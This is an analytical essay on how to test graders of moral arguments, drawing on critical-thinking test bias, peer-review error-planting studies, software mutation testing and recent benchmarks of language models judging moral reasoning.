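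Some of the keyed answers depend on ethical views. In one part of the test, people judge whether arguments about public policy are strong or weak, and the instructions define "should" as whether an action would promote the general welfare of people in the United States. One argument against subsidizing farmers for soil conservation is that taxpayers, whose money it is, already pay too much. The keyed answer is that this argument is weak, but Possin points out that someone who gives priority to rights against interference could reasonably call it strong. The definition of "should" could in principle make the question neutral, because someone who believes in those rights can still work out what would promote welfare, but Possin doubts that the keyed answer is clearly right even by that standard. In its report, the publisher nevertheless tells people who score poorly on this part that they show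 below-average skill at analyzing information "without allowing preferences or emotions to influence evaluations".

In *Problems in Testing Informal Logic Critical Thinking Reasoning Ability*, Ennis had already objected to two items in the same part of the test, both arguments against a strong labor party. The first argument is that such a party would scare off investors and cause lasting mass unemployment. The keyed answer is "strong", but a Marxist might call the argument weak because unemployment would awaken the proletariat. The second is that unions have called strikes in important industries. The keyed answer is "weak", but many conservatives would call the argument strong. Ennis thinks it unfair to mark the Marxist or the conservatives wrong.

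Edward Glaser, who co-wrote the test, replied that only "good" Marxists and other revolutionaries would consider the unemployment argument weak. He thought arguments should be judged from "the Judeo-Christian and democratic value orientation underlying our society". His defense implies that the item tests more than reasoning.

Readers' assumptions about background facts cause a similar problem. In another Watson–Glaser item, a court fines Mr. Brown $500 for the sixth time in a month for keeping his pool hall open after 1 a.m. According to the key, it is "probably true" that staying open was sometimes to his advantage despite the fine. Two specialists in critical thinking disagree about whether a careful reader should lose the mark for answering "insufficient data". Ennis imagines a cautious reader who gives that answer because Brown may have left his son in charge, or because the fines may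 be a disguised payment to officials for his license. Possin defends the key and replies that an explanation can be imaginable without being plausible.

Ennis had the same trouble with a test of his own, in which explorers are missing on a newly discovered planet. The answer key treats the bedding neatly folded in their closets as evidence against the hypothesis that they are dead. But someone who believes that people tidy up promptly after a death could think it irrelevant. Ennis decided to expect the best critical thinkers to agree with the key on such items at least 85 percent of the time, rather than always. On a test like that, a grader who scores 95 percent may share more of the author's assumptions than one who scores 85, without reasoning any better.

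*Critical Thinking about Critical Thinking Tests* notes that mechanically scored questions must not be open to different interpretations, and suggests that this favors invented passages. A tester can state the needed background in an invented passage, but the pool hall and folded sheets passages were still open to different interpretations even though they were invented. A tester still has to ask people with different views to challenge the answer key before using it.

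### Conclusions that graders like

Even a correct key does not remove belief bias, the tendency to judge whether a conclusion follows partly by whether one believes it. Gampa and colleagues found that the liberals and conservatives they tested overlooked flaws in arguments for their own side and rejected valid arguments whose conclusions they disliked.

The two errors need to be measured together. Suppose an opponent of the death penalty judges 40 arguments about it, ten of each kind, with these invented results:

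| Conclusion | Flaw reported in flawed arguments | Flaw reported in unflawed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The state ought to execute | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| The state ought not to execute | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

This grader detects 90 percent of the flaws planted in arguments for execution, but only 50 percent of the same flaws in mirrored arguments against it. A tester who planted flaws only in arguments for execution would miss this gap. The grader's false alarm rates, 50 percent on arguments for execution and 10 percent on arguments against it, help explain the difference. On each side, it reports a flaw 40 percentage points more often when there is one than when there isn't. It is therefore not much better at telling good steps from bad ones in arguments for execution, but is quicker to call them bad. If the false alarm rate had been 10 percent on both sides, the higher detection rate would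 have been evidence of closer reading.

Averaging across graders can hide this pattern. If half the graders are opponents like this one and half are supporters with the reverse results, the average detection rate is 70 percent on both sides. The tester should compare the two sides for each grader separately.

Belief bias also makes some high agreement figures misleading. If every grader opposes the death penalty, they may all accept the same invalid argument against it, and this shared mistake will count as agreement. Evans's participants shared this kind of mistake about syllogisms with believable conclusions. Agreement is better evidence that an answer key is right when the people who agree want different conclusions to be true.

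Language models can have the same bias. Even a model that avoided it in the 2025 syllogism tests may not be even-handed about the death penalty, because those tests did not cover moral conclusions. Asking the same model repeatedly would not reveal a bias, because every run could share it. Mirrored arguments can reveal one even if the tester does not know which side the model favors.

The flaws in a pair of arguments must be equally easy to spot, or the effect of different wording will look like bias. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models make 200 short fallacious arguments more emotional by adding loaded words, vivid images or personal stories, which produced 800 new versions. In one case, a model changed "don't like" to "hate" in a claim that people who don't like K-pop are racist. Three people labeled each argument. They called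 about 91 percent of the originals fallacious, compared with 86 percent of the emotional versions. Their score for identifying the type of fallacy, which reflects both missed cases and wrong labels, fell by about 14.5 percent.

Changes to the arguments themselves may have caused part of the fall. In a preliminary check of eight models, the rewritten versions kept the original reasoning in 89 percent of cases, though Chen and colleagues then used only four of the better models. Every argument in the study also contained a fallacy, so there is no false alarm rate, and the drop from 91 to 86 percent could mean that emotion made readers either worse at noticing fallacies or less willing to object. Either effect is enough reason for a tester to match the tone of the two execution arguments. If one describes a prisoner's last hours and the other only cites murder rates, a gap in detection may have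 nothing to do with the grader's view of execution.

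## Planted errors compared with errors that occur naturally

Matching the tone of two arguments makes a test fairer, but the planted flaws are still artificial. Testers use them to learn how graders would handle mistakes people make unintentionally, and success at catching planted flaws may not predict success at catching those mistakes. The best evidence on this comes from medicine and software, where experts can usually establish whether something is a mistake.

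### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 peer reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Knowing who had written the paper or having to sign their reports made no significant difference. Martyn's *Peer review* (2011) is an imaginary conversation between Socrates and a journal editor, who says that a few reviewers found four or five of the errors and quite a lot found none.

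*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) later tested whether training helps reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. About 600 of them received a paper with nine major and five minor errors. Some then attended a day of training, some received a training package to use at home, and the rest got neither. On a new paper two or three months later, reviewers with the package found 3.14 major errors on average, those who attended the training found 2.96, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. On a third paper, about six months after the training, the advantage was no longer significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combines this trial with three others, 616 reviewers in all, and finds no effect of training, feedback or mentoring on the quality of reviews, though results varied considerably between trials.

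A reviewer who reports few planted errors has not necessarily overlooked the rest. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who received the paper with eight errors, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that her review listed three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the editors wanted one, but they never asked. Schroter and colleagues also suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. This cannot explain all the misses, because nearly a quarter of the untrained reviewers did not recommend rejecting the paper they received after the training period, although the researchers had made it bad enough to deserve rejection. A tester of moral graders can avoid this ambiguity by planting one flaw in each argument or by telling graders to list every flaw they find.

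The result a paper reports can also affect how many errors reviewers notice. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (European Association of Science Editors, 2010) summarizes an experiment with 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals and two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, although the methods were identical. This is another reason to use mirrored arguments, since the conclusion affected experts' scrutiny even without a political dispute.

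Natural errors are harder to count than planted ones because nobody knows the total in advance. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 trial reports, and a senior scientist checked what they found. All four agreed on 479 discrepancies that nothing in the reports could explain. Of these, 62 percent had been noticed by only one of the three readers, and 14 percent by all three. On these figures, each reader found about half on average, but the total leaves out any discrepancy that everyone missed.

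*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. Reviewers did slightly better in the experiments with planted errors, finding a quarter to a third of them. However, leaving out a detail is a different fault from using a bad method, and these studies did not test the same reviewers on both planted and natural errors. They show that reviewers miss many errors of both kinds, but not that skill at finding planted errors carries over to natural ones.

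### Artificial bugs and real ones

Software researchers have tested the link directly. A test suite is a collection of tests that run a program and compare what it does with what it should do. To measure how good a suite is, researchers make many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small artificial bug, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. The share of mutants that the suite catches is its mutation score, which corresponds to a grader's detection rate.

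Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real bugs that developers had fixed in five programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real bugs. Of the real bugs, 73 percent were coupled to mutants, which means roughly that tests able to catch the mutants would also catch the real bug. Another 10 percent would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutant. The remaining 17 percent had no counterpart among the mutants, which Just and colleagues regard as a limit of the method.

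Later work made the link look weaker. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, point out that larger test suites catch more mutants and more real bugs simply because they contain more tests. When they compared suites of the same size, the correlation was weak. Fewer than 1 percent of the mutants behaved like the real bugs, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. Even so, the suites with the highest mutation scores caught significantly more real bugs than randomly chosen suites of the same size, so a very high score was informative even though differences between ordinary scores revealed little.

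Graders who make more objections can have the same advantage as a large test suite. A grader who makes ten objections to every argument will probably find more planted flaws, and more real ones, than a grader who makes two, even if the first is no better at telling a bad step from a good one. So if detection of planted flaws predicts detection of real ones, the cause may just be the number of objections each grader makes. To rule this out, the tester should compare graders who make similar numbers of objections, or limit every grader to one.

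Planted errors are not always easier to detect than real ones. Andrews and colleagues (2005) found that mutants resembled real bugs, but that bugs planted by hand seemed harder to detect. The study used only a few programs, and Papadakis and colleagues report that another team, using one of the same programs, found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real bugs. Still, someone who plants an error by hand may try to hide it, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake. A tester who writes flawed moral arguments by hand could do the same and end up testing puzzle-solving.

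### Language models as error-finders

Recchia and colleagues tested language models from 2024 and 2025 on worked answers in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language with a grammar based on logic. The medical errors were natural: they were mistakes models had made on exam questions. The best model correctly described the error in 80 percent of the flawed answers, compared with 34 percent for a single clinician. Experts wrote the flawed science answers on purpose, and the best model scored 69 percent on those. The lower score doesn't show that planted errors are harder to identify, because the questions also came from different subjects.

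A model could notice that an answer was wrong without being able to explain why. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at separating flawed answers from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error.

The programming results are the most relevant to ethics. Models read arguments about whether a piece of code worked, and the best model identified the error in 77 percent of the flawed arguments. The researchers then kept only the flawed arguments that reached the right verdict about the code for the wrong reasons. The best score fell to 40 percent, and human experts scored 26 percent. Part of the fall may reflect ambiguity, since the experts often disagreed about what was wrong. But readers who see a wrong verdict also know there is a mistake to find, and they can work backward from it. Graders of the execution arguments don't have this clue, because they can't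 look up whether the state ought to execute people.

Xu, Ding and colleagues, in *Socrates or Smartypants*, come closer to comparing natural and planted flaws of the same types. They collected 502 posts from a Reddit forum for bad science questions, such as "Why do meteors always land in craters?" They also generated fallacies by writing a logical rule for each type, asking a language model for facts that fit the rule, and turning the results into sentences. One rule covers applying an instruction beyond its reasonable limits, as when someone reads "lather, rinse, repeat" on a shampoo bottle and concludes that they must wash forever. People write questions like the Reddit ones as jokes, so those fallacies are deliberate too, although Xu and colleagues treat them as real-world fallacies.

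Nine models judged both collections, along with 502 ordinary sentences from the web. They missed almost no fallacies but often reported fallacies that were not there. Their F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms, ranged from about 0.85 to 0.93 on the Reddit posts, though a model that called every sentence fallacious would have scored 0.67. If the models missed nothing, these scores correspond to false alarm rates of about 14 percent for the best model and 37 percent for the worst. The language models in *RTLReviewBench* also tended to report flaws that were not there, rejecting correct hardware designs.

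Xu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to over-analysis by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. For example, Claude 3.7 wrongly flagged a fallacy in the harmless advice that beginners should start with a flat board. The scores only partly support this explanation. DeepSeek's V3 did better than its reasoning model R1, and Claude 3.7 did slightly better without extended reasoning, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did better than GPT-4o. It is clearer that the models raise false alarms than why they do, and newer models may behave differently.

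The models detected fallacies about equally well in both collections, but named the type more accurately when the fallacy was generated. Xu and colleagues think this is because the generated sentences have a more explicit structure. The improvement was especially large for Claude 3.7, possibly because it had helped to generate the sentences and recognized their style. A tester who uses a language model to write flawed arguments should therefore not test the same model on them.

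### How closely a planted moral flaw can resemble a real one

A flaw planted in a moral argument is usually confined to a short passage. The invalid step about prison takes up three sentences, so a grader can find it by checking each inference in turn. People arguing in earnest can spread a mistake over many pages, for instance by defining murder as illegal killing in the introduction and treating it as wrongful killing in the conclusion.

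Peer reviewers may also find local errors easier to detect. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, a further analysis of the *BMJ* trial, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a fault in how a study assigns participants to groups. They warned editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors about a study's context. Locality may not be the only reason reviewers caught biased randomization so often, since reviewers of clinical trials know to look for it. A tester can make a planted flaw less local by putting several paragraphs of accurate background between the two uses of "dangerous".

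Obviousness is harder to reduce, because the features that make a flaw uncontroversial also make it easier to spot. Examples are the opening text in the arguments about "dangerous" people and the side-by-side sentences that restate the claim about prison. Removing these features makes the argument more realistic but gives competent graders grounds to dispute the flaw. This is less of a problem in peer review and programming, because a biased method or a bug that crashes a program is still a defect even when it is hard to see.

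Some errors can also be correctly described in more ways than others. A test suite either catches a mutant or does not, so nobody has to compare descriptions. With written answers, a grader can lose marks for describing an error differently from the expert. Recchia and colleagues gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed answers to the science questions and asked it to describe the first error. Its description matched the expert's in 79 percent of cases, so some apparent misses may be disagreements about where an answer first goes wrong. A planted moral flaw has a known location, but the scoring key still has to allow for different descriptions of it, as with the invalid step about prison.

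The flaws that are safest to plant may also be uncommon in practice. Xu and colleagues attached 621 fallacy labels to the Reddit posts. Only seven were for begging the question and six for inverse error (denying the antecedent), while 189 were for equivocation. The posts are jokes about science, which depend heavily on puns, so the proportions in moral arguments are probably different. But a grader who is excellent at spotting formal errors may rarely use that skill on ordinary essays.

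A tester could check whether planted flaws are a good substitute for natural ones by giving the same graders arguments that people wrote in earnest, such as student essays and newspaper columns. Finding usable examples would take work. In software, Just and colleagues kept only 357 of 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, after discarding bugs they could not reproduce or separate from other changes. People who write moral arguments rarely publish corrections, so the tester would need readers with opposing views on the conclusion to confirm that a step fails. If graders who find more planted flaws also find more of these confirmed flaws, with similar false alarm rates, the planted flaws are a good substitute. The check would still exclude natural flaws that every reader missed or that the readers could not agree on.

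## Recent attempts to grade whole moral arguments

An argument can have none of the flaws discussed so far and still be weak, because its reasons give too little support to its conclusion or because it ignores an obvious objection. Four recent projects try to grade this overall quality. A test with planted flaws would measure some of what they grade, but often only a small part.

### Defending a verdict under questioning

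Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether language models can defend their moral verdicts. They gave nine models 200 dilemmas that have no clearly preferred answer, and did not score the verdicts themselves. The test has four phases:

1. The model reasons about the dilemma, gives a verdict and justifies it.
2. A judge model identifies the type of argument and adapts a standard list of critical questions for that type to the dilemma.
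3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defense.

The types of argument come from a catalog by Douglas Walton and others, which gives the questions that someone using each type must answer. Someone who argues from an expert's opinion, for example, has to say whether the expert knows the relevant field. The objections a model must meet therefore depend on the type of argument it uses, and a utilitarian defense can score as well as a Kantian one.

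The scoring follows Trudy Govier's version of cogency. The judges ask whether the premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient, first for each answer and then for the defense as a whole. A defense fails if it gets the lowest of three possible marks on any criterion. Henselmans and colleagues scored the reasoning before each verdict and the justification after it separately. With two judges, this produced 6,778 scored cases.

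The judges agreed about whether a defense had failed in 89.6 percent of cases. Only 18.2 percent of cases were failures, so much of that agreement could have come by chance, and correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.65. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for 67.8 percent of the failures. Each failed about half the time, and the judges agreed on only about 70 percent of their defenses, for a kappa of about 0.4. That is slightly below the agreement between the two linguists who labeled planted fallacies in news comments.

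Llama did badly partly because it often didn't follow the required answer format, so the judges scored the wrong text. Claude judged its own defenses, but GPT-5.4 failed them as insufficient about as often as Claude did. A human reviewer settled disagreements between the judges.

The judges in this study rarely failed a defense for unacceptable premises, so disputes over which moral premises are acceptable caused little trouble. They almost never failed one for irrelevant premises. Most failures were for insufficiency, meaning that the premises gave too little support for the conclusion. In 144 cases (2.1 percent of the total), a judge found that the model had contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument. All of these also failed for insufficiency, and they make up about 12 percent of the failures. A test limited to flaws that people agree on would catch at most these cases and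 the few defenses that rested on false claims.

The other failures mostly involved hedging. The defenses with the weakest answers were about as long as the strongest, but they used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often than the rest. For example, a model might decide that a doctor should tell a patient the truth about a prognosis, then answer that perhaps the doctor should wait when asked about the patient's fear. A judge may find this defense insufficient, but a doctor who thinks kindness sometimes justifies delay could call the answer wise. Henselmans and colleagues admit that their scoring shows only that the model has narrowed its claim, and they write that whether the narrowing is justified is "a normative question".

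They more modestly describe the method as a "minimal filter" that catches defenses that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. This filter overlaps with a test of agreed flaws. It goes further than planting a contradiction in a passage, because a critical question can lead a model into a contradiction that its original argument did not contain. But the filter tests models as authors of arguments, not as graders. The two judges do the grading, and their agreement is the main evidence that they grade well.

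The study also found that, on at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model justified its verdict with a different type of argument from the one it had used to reach it. Arguments from consequences made up about 8 percent of the reasoning but about 16 percent of the justifications, so someone who read only the justifications would think the models more consequentialist than their reasoning suggests. No search for flaws would reveal this difference, because both arguments may be flawless.

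### Rating how strong an objection is

Whether a reason is strong enough is a question that Cooper and colleagues put to human raters directly. Their dataset, called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), is the one that includes the Aunt Dahlia argument. It consists of short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and ratings of the critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

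| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
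| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Centrality is a graded version of materiality. Suppose a conclusion is true if either of two independent claims is true, and each claim has a 50 percent chance of being true. The conclusion then has a 75 percent chance of being true. A critique that refutes one claim reduces this to 50 percent, a loss of one third, so its centrality is about one third.

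Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Cooper and colleagues compare raters on this product because the two numbers are often hard to separate. Suppose a critique shows that a voting system violates an unimportant criterion. One rater may see this as a successful attack on a minor claim, while another may see it as a failed attack on the major claim that the system is good. Both can arrive at the same low product.

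Planted flaws correspond to the ends of the strength scale. A critique that correctly identifies an invalid step should score close to 1, and one that reports a nonexistent equivocation should score close to 0. Cooper and colleagues found that when raters differed near the ends, there was usually a clear explanation, but between about 0.2 and 0.8, raters sometimes couldn't give any concrete reason for differing.

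Moral objections can easily fall in that middle range. One position in the dataset is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if quotas fail. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, and that planners should not override it even for the sake of equality. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who held the position would already have taken this right into account. The critique contains no invalid step or false statistic, so a tester who planted flaws would have no reason to include it.

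Another position is that using IVF to select a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and selection isn't bad for the child, who would otherwise not have existed. Raters were unsure whether to score the critique on its considerable initial appeal or to mark it down for the known objections to that view. Either choice is defensible, and the scores depend on which one raters make.

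Even so, the raters agreed fairly well. In a trial with 52 critiques, four to six people rated most of them independently and then spent seven or eight hours in discussion. They were instructed not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the dimensions, the raters' scores differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterward. The scores from GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.169. The comparison slightly favors the human raters, since each rater's own scores count toward the average.

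The dataset has since grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of these and is the only rater for many of them. The current score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate that a perfect judge would score about 85 because the human ratings are noisy.

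In August 2026, the best models were still well below that ceiling, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expected them to approach it in about a year. Cooper and colleagues also publish a wider index that measures more than the ability to judge arguments. LMCA counts for 60 percent of it, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up the rest. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The decision theory test was already nearly too easy, with one model answering 98 percent of its questions correctly.

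A correlation also ignores constant generosity. A model that rated every critique 0.2 too high would score the same as one that got the level right. Overrating is a real weakness, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* shows. The project took Qwen 3.6-27B, a language model from Alibaba, and trained it on the LMCA ratings. Before the training, the researchers had it score 100 critiques that the human expert considered nearly worthless, at 0.1 or below:

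| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or above before training | Scored 0.9 or above after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model may have overrated critiques written in fluent, confident prose. But LMCA also includes some model-written critiques chosen because other judge models overrated them, which would exaggerate the gap between the two rows. The trained model kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it had learned more than the wording of particular examples. It may still have learned the expert's taste as well as the expert's skill, since it was both trained and tested on agreement with human ratings.

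A tester can also use agreed flaws to catch graders who accept fluent but mistaken objections. For example, the unflawed argument that the prison service keeps a file on every "dangerous" person uses "dangerous" in only one sense. The tester could show graders a polished objection alleging equivocation in this argument and ask whether the objection is right. Graders should answer no, whatever their ethical views. This test would not show whether they can tell a moderately good moral objection from a very good one.

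### Checklists written by philosophers

MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, grades moral analysis with checklists. Philosophers wrote rubrics for 1,000 dilemmas, typically with 10 to 30 weighted criteria each. A criterion might be that the response identifies everyone the decision affects. A judge model checks whether the response meets each criterion. Even strong models scored only about 60 to 75 percent.

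Under the instructions to the philosophers, each criterion should reflect what most good responses would include and should not depend on one line of argument. This helps avoid grading people on their ethical views. In a hypothetical dilemma about breaking a promise to a friend to help a stranger, a consequentialist would lose marks under the criterion "explains that breaking the promise wrongs the friend even if nobody is worse off" but not under "considers the promise to the friend."

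Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, used GPT-5.4 to check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas against this rule and propose new wording for those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44 percent. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, almost entirely because of the reworded criteria.

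Zhu and Lazar plausibly conclude that the original scores partly reflect how the philosophers wrote the criteria. But the rise in scores is weak evidence by itself, because a more general criterion is usually easier to meet. Both models that revised the criteria were among those that benefited. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three judges they compared, so another judge might have found fewer violations, though all three rated the human rubrics below the models' own. After the revision, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, less than a point below GPT-5.4. Small models may analyze these dilemmas nearly as well as large ones, or the revised checklist may be too easy to reveal the difference.

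Zhu and Lazar also have some evidence that does not depend on the revision. They asked models to write their own rubrics and found 5,181 pairs in which a philosopher's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point. The same responses met the philosophers' criteria 81.4 percent of the time and the models' criteria 89.4 percent of the time. The philosophers often put extra demands into one criterion, such as requiring a solution to be both "suitable and humane", and a response that meets only half of such a criterion gets no credit.

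Models also covered more of the philosophers' points in the rubrics they wrote than in their ordinary answers. Llama 3.2 3B, another small model, covered 81 percent of them when it wrote a rubric, but scored 54 percent when it analyzed the dilemmas. A model may therefore be able to identify a consideration that it leaves out of an answer. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge, however, that listing considerations is different from judging how much each one matters.

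A test limited to uncontroversial flaws would catch very little of what these checklists measure. Leaving out a consideration is seldom an uncontroversial flaw, because people with different ethical views disagree about what is worth considering. In a case of theft, for example, a utilitarian may want to discuss only how much good the stolen money could do, which a libertarian may see no reason to discuss.

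The checklists in turn miss some flaws, although one group of criteria covers whether the reasoning is clear and logical. A response can mention every consideration on the list and then recommend something that does not follow from them. Zhu and Lazar say that judging whether a recommendation fits the reasons behind it would require tests for fallacies and coherence, which the rubrics do not provide. A tester could measure this gap by adding a plain contradiction to a high-scoring response and having the judge score it again. If the score hardly changes, the checklist needs a separate test for flaws.

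### Rewarding the better argument

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper, rewarded a model according to the model's own verdicts on pairs of its arguments, with no outside standard. The researchers drew 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to confirm that each was a real conflict, meaning that, given the facts of the story, a character could fulfill either of two duties but not both. The program checked only a simplified translation of each dilemma into logic, not the arguments that the model went on to write.

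The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, wrote eight arguments for each combination. It then compared all 28 possible pairs in both orders, for a total of 56 judgments. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers told the model to consider 15 aspects of argument quality, including logic, but only its overall preference counted toward the reward, so an argument with an invalid step could still beat a valid one by being more elegant.

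These are some of the results on tests that the model had not trained on:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed when the two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Correct choice of a fable's moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Disputes in which it sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Advice that accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |

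A verdict that depends on which option comes first is a mistake on any ethical view, since the order doesn't affect whether an act is right. Training halved how often the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas changed with the order, but the model got no better at resisting one-sided accounts. It also got slightly worse at interpreting fables, although choosing a fable's accepted moral is a different skill from deciding what someone ought to do. The researchers trained only one small model, once per version of the method, though two other versions had similar results. One used invented dilemmas and the other also applied the reward to the model's private reasoning. Both made verdicts similarly steady without improving resistance to one-sided accounts.

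The reward changed the model's style more clearly than its judgment. After training, the model used "must" and "should" much more often and words such as "because" and "though" less often. It also graded arguments less consistently. Its preference between two arguments written by people depended on the order in which it saw them in 29.9 percent of pairs before training and 38.5 percent afterward. Its verdicts on dilemmas became more consistent over the same training, so a tester cannot use the consistency of one to measure the consistency of the other.

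The researchers compared the untrained judge's choices with human preferences. When the judge chose the same argument regardless of the order in which the two were presented, it matched people's choice 93.3 percent of the time where their preference was strong, but only 55 percent of the time where they were nearly evenly divided. Agreement with people does not show whether the judge notices bad reasoning, because readers may also prefer a fluent argument with a gap in it.

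A tester could check this directly by planting flaws. The tester would give the judge two versions of the case against execution, identical except that one supports its premise about prison by affirming the consequent and the other by a valid step. The judge would compare them in both orders, then do the same with the case for execution. In a second round, the tester would reword the invalid steps with "must" and "clearly" and the valid ones with "perhaps". If the judge preferred the valid step in the first round and the invalid one in the second, the judge would have given confident wording more weight than logic.

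## What a detection rate on agreed flaws supports

Suppose a grader reports 90 percent of the flaws that a tester planted in arguments about execution. The tester would like to conclude that the grader is good at judging moral arguments. In *Critical Thinking about Critical Thinking Tests*, Trudy Govier breaks this kind of conclusion into a chain of inferences. Adapted to graders, it runs:

1. The grader got these items right.
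2. So the grader can get these items right.
3. So the grader can get similar items right.
4. So the grader has the general ability.

### What can break the chain

Right answers don't show an ability if the grader guessed, remembered the answers or learned the tester's habits. Govier mentions magazine staff, used to taking SATs, who correctly answered many questions about a passage they had never read. A grader could similarly learn that the planted flaw is always in the step about prison. Govier also compares answering a question to singing, which people can do badly, and the person who writes the answer key can answer badly too. The inference then fails, because a grader who matches a mistaken key has only made the same mistake as its writer.

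One safeguard is to find out how people reach their answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assessment* praises a test by Stephen Norris and Ruth King on judging which of two statements is more believable. Norris and King interviewed about 100 students on their reasoning and revised the questions until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong answers from poor thinking.

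Whether someone who spots a flaw in one argument will spot it in similar arguments depends on psychology as well as logic. Someone who sees the mistake in "if Fred is thin, he is fit; Fred is fit; so Fred is thin" will surely see it again if Joe replaces Fred. Govier is less sure they would see it in "if mermaids are mathematicians, mathematicians have tails; mathematicians have tails; so mermaids are mathematicians", which has the same form, because the strange content may confuse people.

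An argument's content affects how some language models reason about syllogisms like those in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites evidence that the effect extends to various rules of propositional logic, which covers affirming the consequent.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for caution. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways. Someone who can define a haiku can normally recognize one. The seven models in the study correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94 percent of the time, but they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples of those concepts, where guessing would have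 misclassified half. These models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model can spot equivocation because it can define it well.

The final step depends on what the general ability includes. Henselmans and colleagues report that the models they tested could defend their moral verdicts under questioning but failed tests of whether those verdicts were coherent. Someone who thinks moral competence requires both skills can't infer it from either one alone.

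### Success and failure

Govier argues that inferring a lack of ability from wrong answers has different weak points from inferring ability from right ones. Hardly anyone gets a long series of questions right by accident, but people can easily get many wrong because they were drunk the night before, wanted to annoy the instructor or misread one word in the instructions. A language model can fail because it can't produce the required format. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that about a fifth required specific formats, which can be hard for models to produce. It recommends testing the ability to follow a format separately and allowing retries.

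Govier thinks the last step is stronger for failure than for success because people agree on the minimum skills of a critical thinker but not on the full list. Nearly everyone includes competence in deduction, sensitivity to language and the ability to detect fallacies. Some would add background knowledge, apt analogies or criticism of society's basic assumptions. A person who lacks the minimum is therefore not a critical thinker, but a person who has it may still lack something that others consider essential. Similarly, any good grader of moral arguments should notice when "dangerous" changes meaning. Some people would also expect a good grader to know what prison is like, or to recognize when a right outweighs a benefit.

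Test makers can't easily include these further skills. Govier points out that tests with a fixed answer key must avoid issues that people answer differently because of their political or ethical perspectives. For example, in the four studies reported in *And the Next Thing You Know*, more conservative participants tended to rate slippery slope arguments more favorably. A careful tester might therefore leave such arguments out, although debates about euthanasia often depend on them.

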